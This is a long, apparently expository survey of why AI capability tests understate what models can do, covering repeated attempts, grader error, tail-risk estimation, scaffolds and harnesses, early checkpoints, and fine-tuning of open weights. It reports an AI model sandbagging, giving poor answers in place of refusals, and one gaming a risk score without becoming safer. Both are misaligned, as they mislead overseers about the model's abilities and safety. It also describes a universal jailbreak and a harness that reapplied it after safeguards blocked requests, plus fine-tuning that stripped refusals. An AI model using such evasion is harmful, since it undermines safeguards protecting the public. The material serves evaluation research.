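Results come closest to the formula when success can be checked automatically, for example by running a program's tests or seeing whether an exploit opens the server. But a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers is much less useful when right answers are rare. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts at p = 2%, it will accept 200 right answers and 98 wrong ones, so about two in three accepted answers are right. If it accepts 10% of wrong answers, only about one in six is right. More attempts produce more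 accepted answers, but the share that are right stays the same.

Repeated attempts are a bigger worry in hacking than in some other fields because a hacker knows at once when an attack has worked. Someone with a hundred recipes for a toxin may have to find out in a laboratory which one is right. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues argue that the gap in difficulty between producing an answer and checking one has widened as models take on harder scientific, programming and planning work.

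### Several answers within one attempt

A model can also submit an answer, keep its work and try again. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt, and after each one the scaffold prompted the model to refine its answer or try something substantially different. Half of the attempts included feedback on whether each answer was right or wrong or, on HealthBench, a points score. Nearly half of the published tests they checked don't state how many answers a model may submit, and the others generally allow one.

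The table shows how many percentage points later submissions added to the share of tasks solved on the first submission. A HealthBench task counts as solved here if the answer scores at least 0.38, the median score.

| Benchmark | Average gain | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +6.4 | +5.3 | +7.5 | 3 |
| TerminalBench | +10.4 | +8.4 | +12.4 | 14 without feedback, 5 with |
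| HealthBench | +14.2 | +12.7 | +15.7 | 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +14.4 | +12.7 | +16.0 | 4 without feedback, 3 with |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +17.3 | +9.3 | +25.2 | 12 without feedback, 13 with |

On Humanity's Last Exam, models answered about a quarter of the questions correctly on the first try. Resubmission raised this to about a third without feedback and about half with it. The models had no tools on this benchmark, so feedback was their only way to check their answers. Part of the gain may come from guessing. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions because a model could work through the options, but a model can also guess repeatedly at some short answers.

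Feedback clearly raised the share of tasks eventually solved on only two benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On the other three, the differences in the table could be due to chance. Successful attempts on Humanity's Last Exam took slightly more submissions with feedback than without, which suggests that feedback keeps a model searching when it would otherwise stop. Users often have no one to tell them whether an answer is right, so the smaller gains without feedback are a better guide for them.

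These gains depend on giving credit for any correct answer in an attempt. If only the first answer counts, the gains disappear, and success without feedback falls by roughly 5 to 13 points. Counting only the first or only the last answer lowered scores most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. McFadyen and colleagues report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro because models that found a correct answer kept it. This can only be true when the last answer counts, since later submissions added 12.7 points there even without feedback. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submitted answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

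### One long attempt or ten short ones

A user with a fixed number of tokens can spend them all on one attempt or divide them among several. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt with ten attempts, each a tenth as long, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten solved it. The last column shows roughly how large the total budget must be before ten attempts do better.

| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | Solved with one attempt | Solved with ten | Ten do better from |
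|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |

The top three benchmarks give the model tools and files to work with, and a short attempt may end before the model has made much progress. On the other two, the model only has to write an answer, so even a small budget covers several attempts. On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget into several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, but this is weak evidence because there were only 12 tasks. The comparison holds total spending fixed. Someone with ten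 times the money can make ten full-length attempts, which will solve at least as much as one.

More attempts also give the grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues checked for this by having two stronger models regrade a sample. On Humanity's Last Exam, the original grader had accepted 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, which could inflate the score after ten attempts by about half a point. It had also rejected 22 of 184 right answers, so it was too strict overall, and the 19-point gain on this benchmark looks sound.

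The 28-point gain on HealthBench is more doubtful, and some of it is probably noise. Where the two stronger graders agreed, the original grader's score was more than 0.2 too high on 17% of answers and more than 0.2 too low on 18%. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors do limited damage because they are symmetrical enough to cancel out and are clustered on a few questions. The errors would cancel in an average, but counting the best of ten attempts favors answers that were scored too high.

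### Rare behaviour among millions of requests

After release, most attempts come from people who don't know one another. If they send a million requests a day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, the model will give an average of one harmful answer a day. Researchers studying this problem have mostly tested whether a model will comply with a harmful request, which measures its safeguards more than its skill.

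Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five small safety-trained models 313 plainly worded harmful questions. They first took one answer per question, with the model always choosing its most likely next token. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions, and Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, to 0.3%. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers per question, the share of questions with at least one harmful answer rose to 74% for Llama and 18% for Olmo. Llama also looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B on small samples but less safe beyond about 1,000 answers per question.

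Grader errors matter even more here. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would wrongly flag about 63% of questions after 10,000 answers to each. The grader flagged only 18% of questions for Olmo, so its error rate on Olmo's answers must be lower than that, but errors could still account for some of the increase.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, sampled from this altered model, and corrected for the alteration:

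estimated p = (1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × p_original(x_i) / p_altered(x_i).

Here k is the number of answers, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If the altered model is a thousand times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer gets a weight of one thousandth. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The method requires the model's weights, so testers who can only send the model requests can't use it.

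These more efficient estimates let the researchers measure how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model rephrase each question 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective rephrasing. A tester who tries one wording many times can therefore get a precise estimate that doesn't show how often users who word the request differently will get a harmful answer.

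### Forecasting the worst case from a small sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the riskiest request a model will meet in use from a much smaller test set. Even a request that produced only harmless answers has some probability of producing a harmful one, which they call its elicitation probability. They measure this for every test request and convert it into a score,

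ψ = −log(−log p).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in roughly a straight line as that score increases. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 reaches 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and if the line is straight, it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests. One request in 10,000 should then reach 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460, and one in 100,000 should reach about 1 in 60.

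They tested this on Claude models, with up to 100,000 machine-written requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the key information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the value for the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. In a smaller experiment with real sampled answers, 75% of forecasts were right about whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

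A factor of ten is a large margin of error for a release decision, since a forecast of 1 in 60 could mean a true rate of 1 in 6 or 1 in 600. The method also needs a probability for each request, which requires either hundreds of sampled answers or a fixed target sentence. For a hacking task that takes hours and costs $10 an attempt, a tester will usually have only a handful of failed attempts and the 3/n limit.

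Jones and colleagues assumed that test requests resemble those in use, and they used one model with the same prompt to write both sets. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later tried the forecast on real users' prompts that were labelled toxic in a dataset. They measured the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts differed from the highest probability among another 2,050 prompts by a factor of about 60.

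They show that the forecast can be too low for two reasons. The highest scores may rise faster than a straight line, or the test set may lack some rare and dangerous kind of prompt. They created the second case deliberately in a game where users try to get a secret password out of a model. Optimised attack prompts made up 0.32% of the total. By the formula for repeated attempts, a test set of 44 prompts contains none of these 87% of the time, while a set of 891 contains at least one 94% of the time. If the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no method that uses only ordinary prompts can forecast the worst case. This may be why the forecast was more accurate for the machine-written requests, which were probably more alike than those of real users.

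To fix this, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password game, this cut the squared error about sixtyfold and made leaks much rarer. On the real toxic prompts, a gentler version that changed the model very little cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The training requires a large set of scored prompts, including the rare kinds, and they have tried it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked 8,064 longer replies from each of their larger models and found no leaks from the trained ones.

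## Tools, prompts and agent software that improve after testing

After a model's release, people rewrite the software around it, as well as raising the token budget or making more attempts. Better software can raise a score more than extra tokens do, sometimes while using fewer tokens.

### How the loop works and why outsiders improve it

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, designed the Project Naptime scaffold to imitate how a human researcher looks for flaws. It raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer-overflow tasks from 5% to 71%. The model starts with a plan, such as finding where a program copies text into memory. It requests the relevant function through a code browser, and the scaffold fetches the source code and adds it to the record. The model reads the code, estimates how long an input must be to overflow the buffer, and writes a short Python script to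 produce one. A debugger runs the program on that input and returns what happened. If the attack failed, the model revises its estimate and tries again. When it reports success, a separate program checks the claim. Scaffolds for longer jobs also let the model store notes, so that it keeps its findings after earlier turns have dropped out of the context window.

The loop can break at any of these steps for reasons unrelated to the model's skill. A command may print so much text that it fills the context window, or may never finish. ReAct, a simple published agent design, performed very poorly until METR fixed both problems.

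A repair like this raises a model's score without changing its weights, and a programmer can make it without a data centre. Testers have a few weeks to cover many tasks, while a user may be able to work on a single task with no deadline. Competitions also encourage people to build better software around models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* describes the winning entry in a 2026 contest to play unfamiliar puzzle games. The entry uses a small, freely available model that treats each game as a programming problem and writes and runs Python in a loop. Developers also improve their own software. OpenAI updated the harness of Codex, its programming agent, alongside GPT-6 Astra, so users may have had better software than outside testers had a few weeks earlier.

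### Five kinds of enhancement and a common unit

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) sorted post-training enhancements into five kinds. Tool use lets a model call outside programs, such as a calculator or web browser. Prompting changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding solved examples. Scaffolding structures the work and may divide it among several copies of the model. Solution selection generates many answers and picks one. Data generation produces better material for fine-tuning.

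Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a test of general knowledge may be very different achievements. To compare enhancements across benchmarks, Davidson and colleagues convert each one into a compute-equivalent gain,

CEG = C′ / C.

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the training compute a model of the same family would need to match the enhanced model without the enhancement. A gain of 5 means the enhancement helped as much as training with five times the compute.

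One of their examples comes from a 2021 experiment on mathematical word problems. The researchers had a language model attempt 7,500 problems, then fine-tuned a copy of it to predict whether a solution was right. During testing, the original model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one that the copy rated highest. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) did better than one with 175 billion that had only ordinary fine-tuning. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. Since the smaller model beat it, C′ must be more than 26 times C, so the gain is above 26.

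The table gives one example of each kind. The costs are relative to training the original model and to running it without the enhancement.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
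| Prompting | Chain of thought, which shows the model examples of step-by-step reasoning | About 9 or more on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on programming | None | 80 times |
| Solution selection | Rating 100 solutions and submitting the best | Over 26 on word problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data generation | Fine-tuning on programming puzzles that the model wrote and solved itself | Over 22 on programming | 0.04% | Unchanged |

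An Epoch AI summary estimates that some enhancements give a gain of 5 to 20 times for less than 1% of the training cost. Even a 200-fold increase in running costs matters little to someone who needs only a few answers, because a single answer is so cheap compared with training.

Most of these figures are lower bounds from comparisons that other researchers had published. Where no suitable comparison existed, Davidson and colleagues sometimes assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. For example, one way of training a verifier added 8 points to a mathematics score, while a model trained with 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher. The estimated gain is therefore 200^(8/20), or about 8. The same method gives a gain of 1.2 million for another mathematics model that combined fine-tuning with majority voting. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates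 implausibly high.

The gain also depends heavily on the task. Toolformer's gain was over 20 on factual questions and about 7 on another set of questions, but it had no significant gain in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. The gain can change with model size too. Chain of thought usually helps larger models more, and Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from it when they repeated their estimate with newer models. A high gain can also mean that extra training compute does little for a particular benchmark. Researchers also tend to publish the comparisons that favour their own methods.

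Gains from different enhancements may not multiply, so a tool with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 and a prompt with a gain of 10 may not give a combined gain of 50. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain is usually smaller, because several enhancements may fix the same weakness, but few studies had measured enhancements both separately and together. For many agents, the gain can't be calculated at all. A bare language model can't run code or browse the web at any size, so no C′ would let it match an agent that can. The measure is therefore least useful for hacking and other long tasks, where testers most need to know what a scaffold adds.

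### Why two measurements of GPT-4 differ so much

An experiment with agents avoids this problem by comparing success rates directly. In March 2024, METR published results on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing servers, writing small programs and answering questions using web research. Each agent had 500,000 tokens per task, by which point its performance had levelled off. METR first tested successive versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold, which offered only a command line and Python. The raw model, before OpenAI's post-training, succeeded on 5% of tasks, and the June 2023 version succeeded on 30%. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold produced an improvement of about the same size.

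METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's chat format and added tools for browsing, editing files and looking at images. It also had the model propose eight actions at every step and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose among them. Success rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Each figure has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the true gain could be close to zero or roughly twice as large. Two public agents, AutoGPT and ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent with the same model, so a poor choice of agent software can lower a score.

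METR concluded from these results that testers should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before evaluating it. It concluded more tentatively that large further gains are hard to find once a developer has done this well, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. METR chose tasks partly because GPT-4 agents could sometimes do them, which exaggerates differences between agents, and it spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. Further gains might be larger than METR found, because it could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's public service, and because developers have probably done less to optimise for tasks closer to dangerous capabilities.

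Project Naptime used GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, and gained 69 points on a single attempt, compared with METR's 8. The gains differ largely because the baselines did. METR's basic agent could already reason, run commands and react to the results. Naptime's baseline was Glazunov and Brand's rerun of the original CyberSecEval 2 test, which gave the model a whole source file and required an answer in a fixed format, with no reasoning and no chance to run anything. Naptime allowed up to 16 steps per attempt.

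| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00 in Naptime after ten attempts, but 0.20 with the original prompt after twenty, so repetition alone explains little of the gain. The scores include partial credit, and every success with the original prompt earned only half credit, for producing an input of about the right length.

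The wording of the prompt also affected scores. Neither set-up told the model that it had to exploit a flaw in the program, and the weaker models seemed not to work this out. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score after twenty attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. A tester who saw only the lower score could easily have concluded that the model lacked the skill.

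Gains were much smaller on a second group of tasks, in which the model had to produce an input that crashes a program. Glazunov and Brand removed an easy unintended solution and used the same improved crash detection in both set-ups. With one attempt, GPT-4 Turbo then scored 0.26 with the original prompt and 0.32 in Naptime. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 0.27 to 0.22 in Naptime with one attempt, but rose from 0.32 to 0.58 with twenty. Glazunov and Brand also caution that all these tasks leave out a large part of real security research, which is finding the right place to look in a big system.

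### Recent models in different harnesses

Scaffolds still make a large difference to how well recent models perform. The clearest measurements come from the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which are sets of puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids. It must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid, and it can submit two answers.

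*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system built from existing models, mainly GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The ARC Prize organisation ran the system on ARC-AGI-2's non-public tasks, and it scored 72.9%. The best single models at the time, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54.2% and 54.0%. Land, an independent researcher, developed the system over several months with the help of AI tools.

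The system produces up to 29 candidate answers to each puzzle. Some come from a text version of the grids, some from images, and some from programs that the models write. If the early candidates agree, the system stops to save money. Otherwise, three judge models each compare the reasoning behind all the candidates and select the best two. Land argues that on puzzles that single models can't solve, the right answer is usually a rare one that a majority vote would miss. On the public tasks, judging produced seven more correct solutions than a majority vote did and accounted for 13% of the total cost.

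The 19-point gain comes from both the scaffold and extra computing, since the system makes many more attempts than a single model and costs about $39 per task. The comparison is also inexact, because Land does not describe the system as using GPT-5.2 Pro. But a tester who had run only the two leading models could not have told from their scores that a combination could reach 73%.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with simple games whose rules the model has to discover by playing. Its score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people, so a model that forgets what it has learned and explores again loses points. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the non-public games, which puzzled its developer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning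 after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion, as ChatGPT and Codex do. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to work out each game again at every turn. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score for its own model, but ARC Prize later found an effect in the same direction in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra.

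ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports results from two harnesses on the non-public games. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The table shows the score and total cost (to the nearest thousand dollars) at each reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

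| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

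The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points.

Every run in the Standard harness cost more than any run in the Provider Adapter, so spending more did not make up for the weaker harness. When a low token cap holds an agent back, testers can see in the log that it ran out of tokens and know to raise the cap. But an agent that has lost its earlier reasoning may simply look slow and confused, as GPT-5.6 Sol did to OpenAI's researchers until they examined the harness.

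In the table, Astra unexpectedly did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning writes more of its thinking into the notes, which carry over from turn to turn.

ARC-AGI-3 penalises wasted actions, so it is probably more sensitive to lost memory than most benchmarks, and a gap of 36 points may be unusual. Comparisons between models also have to use the same harness. According to TNW, many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although those scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

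### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

If better models can plan and organise their own work, the gains from scaffolds might shrink with each generation. A commenter on the forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* takes roughly this view of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, and doubts that companies making commercial agent software could raise scores by more than the gap between Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4, even if they tried. This is an informed guess, but METR's 8-point gain is consistent with it.

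Some enhancements have also been built into the models. Chain of thought began as a prompting technique, and OpenAI now trains its models to reason privately before they act, so testers get much of that benefit automatically. Land found that templates telling the models how to approach a puzzle made results worse, as did rounds of refinement, because both reduced the variety of ideas. When ARC Prize ran Astra in a third harness, with a sandbox for running code, the model built its own tools. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict where the patrols would go, and check those predictions against what happened.

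With tools and memory, by contrast, stronger models tend to gain more. On a single attempt, Naptime added 3 points to GPT-3.5 Turbo's score and 69 to GPT-4 Turbo's. Glazunov and Brand explain that smaller models can't reliably chain together the tool calls Naptime requires. Davidson and colleagues also found that larger models often gain more from enhancements. On ARC-AGI-3, better memory added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 36 for the stronger Astra at maximum effort, though Sol's gain was measured on the public games and Astra's on the non-public ones.

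These findings are consistent if advice on how to think loses its value as models improve, while access to tools, feedback and earlier work does not. A strong model may plan better than any template its user could write, but it can't use reasoning that the harness has deleted, and it can do more than a weak model with the same debugger. The claim that stronger models need less scaffolding would then hold for instructions but not for tools and memory. This explanation rests on a handful of cases, but it suggests that a scaffold testers refined for one generation of models may hold back the next, either by steering it too closely or by leaving out tools that earlier models could not use.

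### Choosing a harness and reporting it

In May 2026, two months before the discovery about GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI advised outside evaluators to choose a harness based on the claim a test should support (*A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, 2026). To find out what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest set-up a capable user could reasonably build. To compare models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one shared harness or a set chosen in advance. To test safeguards, they should build the strongest attack the relevant kind of attacker could manage, including any software the attacker would write.

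Scaffolds can help people get past a model's refusals as well as use its skills. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, it found a jailbreak (a way of making the model answer requests it should refuse) that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. AISI then used Codex to build a harness that inserted the jailbreak automatically and kept it in place from turn to turn, even after the safeguards had blocked a request.

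For capability tests, the playbook treats avoidable under-elicitation as a measurement failure. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own simulated networks when the harness used compaction. OpenAI asks evaluators to run its models in Codex at least once as a baseline, so that they don't rely only on a more basic interface than users have. Another scaffold may still do better, as METR's usual one appeared to with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI says a custom harness for every model and task would be ideal but impractical. The strongest set-up in a test will therefore usually be weaker than the best one somebody later builds for a particular purpose.

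The playbook also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success, which reflects both the quality of the set-up and the number of attempts. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a user will spend c/p on average to succeed once. At $10 an attempt and a 2% success rate, that is $500, which many attackers could afford. A new scaffold that raised the success rate to 10% at the same price per attempt would cut the cost to $100. If performance is still rising when the evaluators have done all they can, OpenAI wants them to report the result as a lower bound.

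Published research is far from this standard. *Frontier Lag* covers 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education and other fields. Only 21.2% of the full texts that tested a model with a reasoning mode state whether it was on. Astra's score in the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on this setting and the level of effort. The test date appears in 18.4% of the full texts, so readers of the rest can't tell which version of a tool or harness was current. Yet about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested.

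The audit also measures how far the models tested in papers lag behind the best available, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best model in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of testing, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers don't give a test date, so the audit generally assumes that their testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that state a date and have a score on the index, the median gap is only 3.52 points. That may be because these papers are more careful, but the 10.45-point figure depends a good deal on the assumed dates. A language model extracted most of the data, and human coders checked a sample.

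*Frontier Lag* illustrates how shortcomings in a test's set-up could compound. If a test falls short in nine ways and each leaves 95% of the model's performance intact, together they leave 0.95^9, or 63%. A second example, with factors taken from published scores, leaves only about 12%. That figure is much less reliable, because four of its factors also involve a change of model and because the calculation assumes that the shortcomings are independent. Like compute-equivalent gains, they may overlap, and fixing one may make up for another.

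## Differences between the model tested and the model used

Larger budgets, more attempts and better software all improve a model's performance without changing its weights. But testers may have different weights from the ones people end up using, and even the same weights can perform worse in a test than elsewhere.

### Early checkpoints and short testing periods

During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Outside testers who must report before release sometimes test a checkpoint that the developer then trains further.

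In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to show that the success rate doubled. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Only the newer checkpoint also completed AISI's other simulated attack, which is better evidence of an improvement.

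Testing an early checkpoint usually understates what the released model can do, because further training tends to add skill. A near-final checkpoint reduces the problem. OpenAI's researchers used one to study gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish. They considered the checkpoint's capabilities similar to those of the final version, but warned that their figures are not exactly comparable with those for the released model.

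Testers are also short of time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, testers can design tests for the specific model, fix faults in their set-up and rerun everything. Hacking tests have become slow. On Zero Energy, AISI's newest simulated network, the median successful run by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Fewer than four such runs fit into a week if done one after another. Testers can do many runs at once, but if they find out at the end that a tool was broken, they have lost nearly two days.

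Some evaluators don't get access to the model before release. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. In October, Britain's AI minister said that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name all the models (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). An evaluator without access can only extrapolate from an earlier model, which is a much bigger step than extrapolating from one checkpoint to the next.

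### Refusals that look like inability

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, gives an extreme example. On one set of biology questions requiring long written answers, the model OpenAI intended to release scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it scored higher than human experts. The two kinds of training overlapped, so the result does not show how much of the increase came from each, but the original score clearly did not measure what the model knew.

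The other three biology tests in OpenAI's own set caused few refusals because their questions are mostly about ordinary laboratory work. Refusals therefore distort scores most on the tests that come closest to real misuse, which are also the most relevant to a capability threshold.

A model's safeguards can hide what it is able to do, so evaluators ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. They may also ask the developer to switch off its classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Without this access, evaluators have to test the public product with its safeguards in place. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on the number of requests may keep evaluators from collecting enough data for a statistically significant result. Evaluators who can read the model's reasoning have a better chance of telling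 whether it refused a task or couldn't do it.

Tests of a helpful-only version show what users can get from the released model only if those users can defeat its safeguards. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 as a stand-in for what someone could get by jailbreaking the model or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. Such a test overstates the danger from ordinary users but may be about right for skilled attackers. AISI's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking misuse suggests that such attackers exist.

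*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) warns that if a model is trained only to stop refusing openly, it may learn to give poor answers instead. A tester would then see a model that cooperates but seems to lack the skill being tested.

### Fine-tuning after release

Anyone who can download a model's weights can train it further, and the developer cannot stop them or take the weights back. Testing only the released version therefore leaves out the further training an attacker could do. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at the company trained it further, as an attacker might, to try to find out how dangerous it could become.

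They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what earns a reward. One part of the training cut refusal rates to nearly zero without damaging the model's general ability. The rest aimed to make the model as capable as possible in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in hacking, where it practiced on exercises that required breaking into a system.

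In biology, the fine-tuned model did one point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for this. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, helped run four more tests, on which the model did about as well as o3 on average. In hacking, the model did worse than o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" capability level in both fields, so it concluded that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss was below that level. This conclusion contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

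The researchers also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download. Their fine-tuned version was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. But on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model matched or nearly matched the released version of gpt-oss. The researchers did not fine-tune the competing models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much the fine-tuned gpt-oss added.

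This is a much stronger test than measuring how often a released model refuses. The result still depends on OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below the threshold, and OpenAI also made the decision to release. It also reflects the methods of 2025. Wallace and colleagues found that a majority vote among many answers did not help on two biology tests, and that the scaffolds they briefly tried for hacking added very little. The gains from Naptime and later harnesses suggest that someone with a better scaffold could get more out of the same weights years later.

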